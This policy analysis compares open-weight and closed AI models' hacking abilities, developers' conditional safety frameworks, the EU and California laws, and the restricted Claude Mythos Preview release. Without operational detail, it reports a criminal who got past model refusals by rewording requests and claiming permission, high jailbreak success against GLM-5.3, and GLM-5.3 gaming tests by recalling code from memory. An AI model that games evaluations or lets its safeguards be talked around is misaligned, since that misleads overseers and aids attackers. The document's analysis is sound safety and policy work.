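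- The company A Security planted 14 flaws in each of several web applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them per run. GLM-5.3 found 86%, as did the best of five closed-weight models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The test included nothing from Anthropic, so it does not show that open-weight models had reached the frontier even at this task.

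A single figure for hacking therefore obscures how much the lag varies by task. By late 2026, a restraint regime meant to keep flaw-finding ability from the public would have had almost no head start left, while one concerned with reliable, unaided attacks on whole networks would still have had some.

### Other abilities

CAISI also estimates the lag across several fields. Its method treats AI models as students and test questions as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model solves the task with probability

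p = σ(θ − δ),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability and difficulty are the same. On the scale that CAISI publishes, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In its evaluation of V4-Pro, CAISI (2026) gave the model 800 points and GPT-5.5, from the same month, 1,260. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4-Pro would succeed about 7% of the time.

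That put V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own results suggested only two. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and two of them use questions that are not public. On one of these, which involves rewriting programs in another language, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the other, a set of abstract puzzles, they scored 46% and 79%. In mathematics they were almost level, so a developer that chooses its own tests can easily make the lag look short.

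Gaps on knowledge tests are small partly because the scores are near their ceiling. In CAISI's late 2025 evaluation, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3% on a broad test of academic knowledge, half a point below GPT-5. On a set of hacking problems, it scored 40%, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models had trailed restricted ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026 on its general index, which combines many tests. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Quantifies the Open vs. Closed AI Gap* gives a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points for the gap. The lag had widened slightly since October 2025, up from an earlier estimate of three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed over roughly the same period, so there is no single trend.

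Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The next table compares the main estimates.

| Ability | Open-weight model | Lag in months | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 | AISI |
| Narrow hacking tasks | V4-Pro | 5 | AISI |
| Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 | AISI |
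| Hacking, combined score | GLM-5.2 | 4 | CAISI |
| Hacking, combined score | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 | Barry |
| General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 | CAISI |
| General ability | V4-Pro | 8 | CAISI |
| General ability | average since January 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Visual reasoning | best available | about 7 | Epoch AI |

CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 suggest that open-weight models are closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall capability, while Epoch AI's suggest the opposite. The measured gap depends at least as much on the test and model chosen as on the skill being measured.

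There is much less evidence about biology, where an old capability may stay dangerous for longer. CAISI checked how willing GLM-5.2 was to answer sensitive biological questions and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct. OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss further to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as described in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025). The resulting model was still weaker than o3, a closed-weight model OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. This is only one comparison, from August 2025, and OpenAI had judged gpt-oss fit to release.

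Forecasts of the lag have been inaccurate so far. In June 2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended a downward trend on a general index and projected that the lag would reach zero around 3 December. The post was partly a joke, but the date has passed and the strongest models are still closed-weight.

### Where the measurements can go wrong

Evaluators may underestimate what a model can do. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Such errors can be large compared with the lag. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises a study that rates models by how long a human expert would need for the tasks they can do half the time. The study put GLM-5, from February 2026, 5.7 months behind the frontier. GPT-5.3-Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours, but this rose to 10.5 hours when the researchers repeated its failed tasks with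 a larger budget for reasoning. Ability on this scale has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget was worth about ten months of progress, more than the measured lag. A fair comparison has to give open and restricted models similar resources.

Others can train a downloaded model further, so its score on release day is a lower bound on what it can reach. Zhipu more than doubled its ExploitBench score from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. Both use the same base model, so the gain came from further training alone.

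Some errors make open-weight models look stronger than they are. Clark suspects in *Import AI 465* that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 to popular tests at the expense of its more general abilities. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 broke instructions in Irregular's tests. According to Realtid, code recalled from memory contributed to about 80% of the model's successful runs when it had to find flaws that the testers had planted in public software. A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted flaw by comparison, but this would not help it find an unknown one.

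The simulated networks are also easier to attack than well-defended real ones. The Last Ones has a route deliberately built in for the attacker, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. This helps every model, but perhaps not equally, since alarms would hurt a clumsy attacker more than a careful one. Tests on real software avoid part of the problem. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that an attacker would still have to get victims to visit a malicious website.

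Comparisons of models' full abilities also don't measure what ordinary users can get from them. In the joint assessment of Kimi K3, AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which remain on in the public versions. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. An open-weight model may therefore be the most useful one available to an attacker without special access, even if it is six months behind.

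Finally, evaluators can date a closed-weight capability only from a model they know about. If a developer had a model for two months before announcing it, open-weight models trail the frontier by two months more than measured. Their makers do not necessarily need two more months to catch up, because they also finish training before they publish. The extra months help defenders only if somebody uses the unreleased model to find and repair flaws.

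## Which developers are bound, and which promises depend on rivals

A lag gives defenders time only if the leading developers hold back or protect their strongest models. Most of these developers' promises are in voluntary safety frameworks, in which a company names the capabilities it considers dangerous and says what it will do when a model reaches one. OpenAI and Anthropic both allow themselves to do less when their rivals do less. The European Union and California now require safety measures from some developers, but both leave much of the detail to the companies and would struggle to enforce their rules against a foreign developer that only publishes weights.

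### What the companies promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. It deals only with harm that kills or seriously injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" level if it makes an existing route to such harm much easier, for example by helping a novice produce a known biological weapon. OpenAI promises not to release a High model without adequate safeguards. A "Critical" model opens up a new kind of threat, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. For a Critical model, OpenAI promises safeguards during development too, and says it will halt development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve.

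The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets four thresholds: help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems in a position to sabotage important work, and the automation of research. None is specific to hacking. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans next to more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It intends to keep its existing protections against known biological weapons, such as filters and checks on trusted users, whatever its rivals do. For AI that automates research, it recommends that the industry adopt security that could withstand the most capable states, but its own plan is to fund research into such security, monitor its internal work closely and publish reports on the risks.

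Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next danger level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

Google DeepMind published its current framework in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, explains that the company defines "critical capability levels" and a response to each, but still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability. According to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, DeepMind's researchers wrote that the security recommendations in the previous version work only if the whole industry adopts them. Protecting Google's weights achieves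 less if a thief can steal an equally dangerous model from another developer.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published safety frameworks, including Meta and xAI. Meta's framework allows it to stop work on models it considers too risky to release, according to iTnews. METR's list predates Anthropic's February 2026 revision and includes no Chinese developer. Chinese companies' restraint is easier to see in decisions about individual models, such as Moonshot's removal of hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro and Zhipu's short delay before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. Neither decision commits the company to do the same with its next model.

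### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI says it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must announce it publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain "more protective than the other AI developer", with evidence to support that. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after its publication.

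One developer's choice could lower the general standard as follows:

1. OpenAI builds a model with High hacking ability and protects it with strict filters.
2. A rival releases a model at the same level with weak filters.
3. Attackers can use the rival's model, so OpenAI's strict filters now prevent less harm.
4. OpenAI judges that looser filters would add little to the overall risk, announces the change and stays somewhat stricter than the rival.
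5. A third developer that reasons in the same way can now point to two models with weaker protection than its own.

The requirement to stay stricter than the rival may still allow very weak safeguards, because the cost of defeating safeguards differed more than a hundredfold among four leading models in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without this clause. The company's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own senior staff, weighs the risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it doesn't have to announce that it has lowered its standards unless it uses the formal clause. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, similarly describes acceptable risk as depending partly on "the broader risk landscape".

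The thresholds are harder for rivals to weaken because they use fixed baselines. OpenAI judges whether a model gives a novice meaningful help with biological weapons by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic compares a model's help with new biological weapons to what would be possible if the best AI models were still those of 2023. A rival's release therefore cannot bring a dangerous model below the threshold, although it can change how the company responds to the danger. If the comparison were with last month's models instead, a long series of small improvements might never count as dangerous.

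Anthropic promises extra restraint when its competitors' position allows it. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
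| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay until it can |
| At least one close competitor is careless, or its safety measures are unknown | No specific delay, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause |

The last row describes the weakest-link problem, in which a single competitor can release Anthropic from its promise even if all the others are careful. If each of five competitors independently has an 80% chance of providing strong evidence of its safety, the chance that all five do so is 33%. With ten competitors, it is 11%.

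The promise that applies when Anthropic is ahead may not last long either. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story on WPXI. A company with a three-month lead that stops to improve its safeguards will lose that lead in about three months.

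The two companies' commitments also differ when a company cannot tell how careful its rivals are. OpenAI must keep its safeguards in place until it confirms that a rival has been careless, and only then can it use its clause. Anthropic remains free to proceed, because its promise to match competitors applies only when it has strong evidence that they are careful. Companies often lack this information. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, says the company increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers have comparable standards.

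Competitors can also raise standards. If one adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay. A wider restraint regime would also make some precautions easier. In its security recommendations, Anthropic assumes that developers bound by a credible regime need not worry about stealing one another's weights, so each new member would be one fewer potential attacker for the others.

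### The argument from marginal risk

The companies give two main reasons for wanting this freedom. The first is Anthropic's prediction that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. The second is that strict safeguards achieve little when a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere. This second argument is about marginal risk, the risk that one developer adds to what others have already created.

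An adapted version of the formula for the unilateralist's curse illustrates the weakest-link problem. Suppose six models have the same dangerous ability. An attacker has a 60% chance of getting past the safeguards of one careless developer's model and a 5% chance with each of the other five, and the chances are independent. The attacker then has a 69% chance of getting past the safeguards of at least one model. If one careful developer relaxes its safeguards so that the attacker's chance with its model rises from 5% to 20%, the overall chance rises to 74%. Without the careless developer, the same change would have raised the overall chance from 23% to 35%.

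If the careless developer's model helped every attacker, the other five developers would add nothing to the risk, but their safeguards would still hinder legitimate users such as Hugging Face. In that extreme case, relaxing those safeguards could do more good than harm.

The argument becomes weaker when several developers use it. If all five careful developers relax their safeguards in turn, each adds at most five percentage points to the attacker's chance of success, but together they raise it from 69% to 87%. If the careless developer then made its model as hard to misuse as the others' originally were, the attacker's chance would fall only to 69%, compared with 26% if the others had kept their safeguards. The developers of closed-weight models could tighten their safeguards again, but each could point to the others' relaxed safeguards as a reason to wait.

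A rival's model may also be less dangerous than its capability level suggests. OpenAI's clause refers to broad levels of capability, and two models at the same level can differ widely. GLM-5.3, for example, kept up with the best closed-weight models at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. A company with a stronger model could not assume that relaxing its safeguards would add little risk just because attackers already had GLM-5.3. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should account for this difference, if the company applies it strictly.

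Critics also doubt that conditional promises change what companies do. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article, calls Anthropic's earlier pledge to slow down if every rival did the same "a pledge that never has to be kept". GovAI fears that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but it still prefers a company to be honest about its constraints.

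Conditional promises can work in a game like Anarchia, but only if players can see what the others have done. Outside inspections of safeguards would therefore strengthen Anthropic's promise more than OpenAI's, because they could provide the evidence that makes Anthropic's promise binding.

### Whom the laws bind

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Openly licensed models below that threshold are exempt from some of the paperwork, but developers of those above it have the same safety duties as developers of closed-weight models. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, and can fine a developer up to 3% of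 its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If a developer of such a model has yearly revenue above $500 million, it must publish a safety framework and follow it. Smaller developers of these models must still publish basic information about them and report serious safety incidents. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. Like the European Act, the law does not ban open-weight releases.

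| Model | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, large developer | Full safety duties if offered in the EU | Published framework, reports on models and incidents |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, smaller developer | Full safety duties if offered in the EU | Reports only |
| Between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP | Full safety duties if offered in the EU | Generally none |
| Open-weight, below 10²⁵ FLOP | Few duties, unless the Commission designates the model as a systemic risk | Generally none |
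| Used only inside the company | Largely outside the Act | A large developer's framework must cover internal use if the model is above 10²⁶ FLOP |

Some capable open-weight developers may be below both thresholds. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which may be incomplete, included none from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba by mid-2025. If the thresholds stay the same while training becomes more efficient, developers will be able to train more capable models without crossing them.

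Another gap concerns people who modify a downloaded model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, they generally take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. Removing a model's refusal training takes far less compute, so a person who does this will probably not count as the developer of a new model, though they may break other laws by using the result for a crime.

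Even a law that covers a developer may be hard to enforce against it. A European fine could hurt Alibaba and Tencent because they have international businesses, but a small Chinese laboratory that only uploads its weights may have no European assets or customers. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the market, but it cannot retrieve copies people have downloaded. Governments also have other tools. The United States intervened in some releases in 2026, and China's draft export controls could bind developers that European and Californian regulators cannot easily reach.

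#### What a covered developer must do

The laws leave much of the content of a safety framework to the company that writes it. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework but allows it to change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore does more to stop a company from secretly breaking a promise than to stop it from openly replacing that promise with a weaker one.

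The European Union's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, is more demanding in one respect. It commits signatories to a "state-of-the-art" framework and requires them to meet or exceed the best existing practices (METR 2025). One developer's improvement therefore raises the standard for everyone, while OpenAI's clause allows the standard to fall if a rival is careless. Signing is voluntary, however. Meta declined in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and the first list of signatories included no Chinese company. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act, but they can propose other ways to do so.

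A company can also keep its legal duties separate from its more ambitious promises. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it complies with SB 53 and the European code. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in separate documents. SB 53 probably doesn't oblige a company to keep a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy.

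Voluntary policies may still matter for future law. GovAI notes that they served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. If leading companies make more of their promises conditional on one another, lawmakers who copy industry practice may write weaker rules.

### From promise to conduct

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, it determined that its model Astra might have reached that level in hacking, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it had. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework. A critique from when that framework came out, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical models.

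The framework called for a halt in development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. In practice, the company stopped some of the work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that it suspended one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run of that type on hold. Many tasks involving Astra also stopped, but others continued under stricter security rules. OpenAI kept its promise only if those rules amounted to the safeguards it had said it would specify, and OpenAI itself judged whether they did. The restraint was still a burden on the company, which estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company later held back another model, GPT-6.1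 Astra, until it could meet its safety standards.

In a review of its policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one set of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the resulting risk minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The promise to pause is a more serious example of how little a written commitment can guarantee, because Anthropic's own rules allowed it to replace the promise, and it did so after about two and a half years. The company now commissions a roughly annual outside review of whether it follows its policy, but the reviewers check procedures, not whether its decisions were safe.

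Companies can also do more than they have promised. In November 2026 Anthropic said it would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check when the training begins. But it notes that Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk, which makes the delay more likely to be real. Even a real delay would not show whether Anthropic would wait again if a less careful rival were about to overtake it.

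## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, and withheld it from general release. Selected organisations could use it to repair software before attackers obtained a similar model. By one measure their head start lasted 140 days, until anyone could download a model that built browser exploits about as well. Defenders found thousands of serious flaws in the first weeks, but they could not repair them nearly as fast.

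### From April to August

Anthropic (2026) wrote that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to share the model with eleven partners, among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

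OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in the same month and ran a parallel programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which was also meant to give defenders a head start.

On 2 June the American government published an executive order under which federal agencies would screen selected frontier models for up to 30 days before release, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). A week later, Anthropic released two versions of a successor to Mythos Preview. Claude Mythos 5 went only to vetted organisations, while anyone could use Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with added safeguards. When a request to Fable 5 touched on hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

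On 12 June Amazon told White House officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both new models. Anthropic found the rule too complex to apply selectively, so it withdrew the models everywhere until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the June order had presented the government's reviews as voluntary.

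The controls stopped Anthropic immediately but did not apply to its Chinese rivals. On 16 June Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.2, which CAISI rated as similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6 from February. For two weeks, customers could not use Fable 5 with its safeguards but could download a weaker model whose safeguards were easier to remove. The shutdown also raised doubts about the reliability of American AI and gave Chinese companies an opportunity abroad, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*. The Stimson Center says the government had recently clashed with Anthropic over military use of its models, so some people suspected that the controls were partly a punishment.

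Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its weights on 25 August. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that the company presented the model as a challenge to restricted access. Zhipu argued that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's had arrived.

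### How long the capability stayed exclusive

Whether another closed-weight model matched Mythos Preview within weeks depends on which version of Mythos Preview is compared. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) explains that some evaluators had tested an early internal version, and that GPT-5.5 was very close to it. Glasswing members received a stronger version. On an index that combines about fifteen hacking tests, Epoch AI put that version seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 three months ahead (1 to 5 months). AISI also found the newer version stronger than GPT-5.5. In *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Shah (2026) reports that it was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a second simulated network, which it did in three of ten attempts.

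OpenAI matched Anthropic more clearly in June. Its specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it had just made more capable and more permissive, outperformed even Mythos 5 on key tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Anthropic had lost its monopoly, but the capability had not spread to the public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that both companies required organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models.

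The general release of Fable 5 came after 63 days, or 85 counting to its return in July. This measure is the least informative of the three because the safeguards blocked the skills that had worried Anthropic in April. Most customers got a better general-purpose model, but their help with hacking came from an older one.

An open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched Mythos Preview, at least on browser exploits. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 successes for Mythos Preview. If the attempts were independent, two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about half the time. The Straits Times reports that CAISI estimated GLM-5.3 to be around four months behind the American leaders. That also suggests it was at about the level of April's frontier.

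| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 comes close to an early version of Mythos Preview | April | 23 at most |
| Fable 5 becomes generally available with safeguards | 9 June, then again on 1 July | 63 or 85 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber beats Mythos 5 on key tests | by 23 June | 77 at most |
| GLM-5.3 nearly equals Mythos Preview at browser exploits | 25 August | 140 |

By December 2026, an open-weight model had matched the skill that most distinguished Mythos Preview. The evidence for a match across all hacking tasks is weaker. Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed-weight models on Epoch AI's index, comparable to those from before April. If that lag had held, an open-weight model would have fully matched Mythos Preview in October or November. But GLM-5.3 was still the top open-weight model on the index when Barry published, and Moonshot deliberately weakened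 the hacking skills of the model it released in October.

Even so, the head start was shorter than many people expected. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, forecast in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that China could match Opus 4.6 by September and Mythos Preview by November "or sooner". The match for Opus 4.6 came in June, and the match for Mythos Preview, for exploits, came in August. In April, Nathan Lambert had estimated in Interconnects AI's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that open models usually take 6 to 18 months to reproduce a capability.

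### What defenders did with the time

In a progress report on 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

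Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code a great many other products use. Its figures for high- and critical-severity flaws show where the work slowed down:

| Stage reached by 22 May | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rates the flaw as high or critical | 6,202 |
| Security researchers check it | 1,752 |
| They confirm that it is real | 1,587 |
| They confirm that it is high or critical | 1,094 |
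| Anthropic reports it to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers patch it | 75 |

Anthropic skipped the checking stage for some flaws because maintainers asked to receive them unchecked. Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but if that covers only completed patches, the final average will be longer.

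In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Schneier objected that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust data it would not release. The count of fixes was low partly because the report came 45 days after the announcement, and the software industry normally allows 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw. Anthropic also thinks it missed some patches that were released without a public notice. Publishing the details early would have helped attackers. That was a reasonable excuse for secrecy in May, but it is weaker once users have installed the fixes.

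Companies that repaired their own code moved much faster. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security service patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already publicly available, so some of this defensive work did not depend on restricted access.

Epoch AI looked for independent evidence in public records of software flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The timing fits the release of Mythos Preview, but the organisations were also spending far more on searching for flaws, partly with Anthropic's credits. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a code library that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model was a major advance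 in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered, which still saves scarce human time.

#### Who had access

Glasswing's first members were mainly large American technology companies. IAPS points out that they did not appear to include Siemens, Rockwell or Schneider Electric, whose products control power grids, water plants and factories. European governments complained that a private American company was making decisions that affected their security. The White House reportedly resisted Anthropic's plan to add 70 organisations, according to Just Security. Meanwhile, despite the restriction, at least one unauthorised group had reached the model through one of Anthropic's vendors.

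#### How slowly patches spread

A patch protects nobody until users install it. IAPS cites a survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, in which only 15% installed patches at least once a month. Nearly half blamed a shortage of staff or expertise, and about as many feared interrupting their operations.

Suppose Anthropic reported a flaw on 22 May and the maintainers took the average two weeks to fix it. A water company that updates its systems every three months might not install the patch until 4 September, ten days after the release of GLM-5.3. Attackers could also have used the patch to find the flaw. According to IAPS, the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first confirmed use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026.

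Such attacks have also become cheap. Anthropic's researchers gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about two Chrome flaws, and it combined the flaws into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

### The dispute over restriction

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that governments could not keep dangerous models from criminals. One of Uren's examples is a young man in Addis Ababa who hacked at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He carelessly edited his CV on a server he had broken into, and he often gave the models only vague instructions. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and insisted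 that he had permission. Uren thinks the man could now do the same with an open-weight model on his own computer.

The example shows that ordinary hacking does not require a frontier model, and that safeguards cannot reliably tell a criminal from a security tester. Restricting Mythos Preview could not have stopped this man, but Anthropic was trying to contain the ability to build sophisticated attacks without human help. Uren accepted that open-weight models could not yet run fully automated campaigns. When he called the debate moot, the best open-weight model was level with a closed-weight model from February, and defenders still had two months before GLM-5.3.

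Schneier adds that a model's abilities depend partly on its harness, the software that gives it tools and coordinates its work. The Czech company Aisle says it reproduced Mythos Preview's discoveries with a smaller model and a better harness. If so, withholding the model did little to restrict the ability to find flaws. This is consistent with Epoch AI's doubts about how much Mythos Preview had advanced that ability. The argument is less persuasive for exploits, where the model's lead was large. Schneier also worries that newer models will attack code written by older ones, so defenders will keep needing the best models available.

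In April, Lambert made a narrower objection. He thought critics of open-weight models were merging two questions: whether such models would stay equally close to the frontier, and whether a danger in one field justified opposing open models in general. He preferred to measure hacking ability separately and regulate it if necessary. He also pointed out that having a model's weights doesn't mean being able to run it, and roughly estimated that a model like Mythos Preview would need about 100 high-end chips, at around $10,000 a day. The $20.40 attack suggests that this barrier did not last, at least for some tasks. Separating the questions is still useful, because a rule against all open-weight models would also cover many that add nothing to attackers' abilities.

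Lambert saw value in delay. He called the usual gap between closed and open models "a total blessing" because it gave people time to watch the frontier while a useful open ecosystem survived.

The Stimson Center objects more to how restriction affects everyone else. A few companies and agencies decide who may use the strongest models, and they can abuse that power. For example, when Anthropic suspected distillation, it at first switched Fable 5 users to the weaker model without telling them. After researchers complained, Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. The Center also fears that controls on access draw money and attention away from defence. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's budget for 2027.

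The proposed cut does not show that restriction displaces defence, since the administration might have wanted the cut anyway. Glasswing combined limited access with funding for repairs. The concern about power is harder to answer, because the June export controls showed how abruptly a government could take a model away from everyone. Even the Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind.

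### What makes delay valuable

Just Security and IAPS agree with the critics that Mythos-level ability would spread, but they consider the delay useful if defenders act during it. IAPS recommends federal money for repairs, rewards for people who find or fix flaws in open-source software, and a version of Glasswing for industrial equipment.

A simple model shows why the speed of repair matters so much. Suppose defenders close half of the remaining dangerous flaws every h days. After a head start of D days, the share still open is

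2^(−D/h).

With a head start of 140 days, 34% of the flaws remain if h is 90 days, and 77% remain if h is a year. In the slower case, either doubling the head start to 280 days or halving the repair time would reduce the share to 59%.

The length of the head start depended on Zhipu's progress, but Anthropic could help with repairs. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed. The formula overstates how much a head start helps old equipment whose makers no longer issue patches, because that equipment will stay unpatched however long the head start is. It needs other protection, such as isolation from the internet.

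### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had published the weights in April. In early October Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine", because GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold and little seemed to have changed in the month after its release. A wave of disclosures of critical flaws in popular software followed, which people called Black October. On 30 October Lambert still largely defended his view, but he admitted he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

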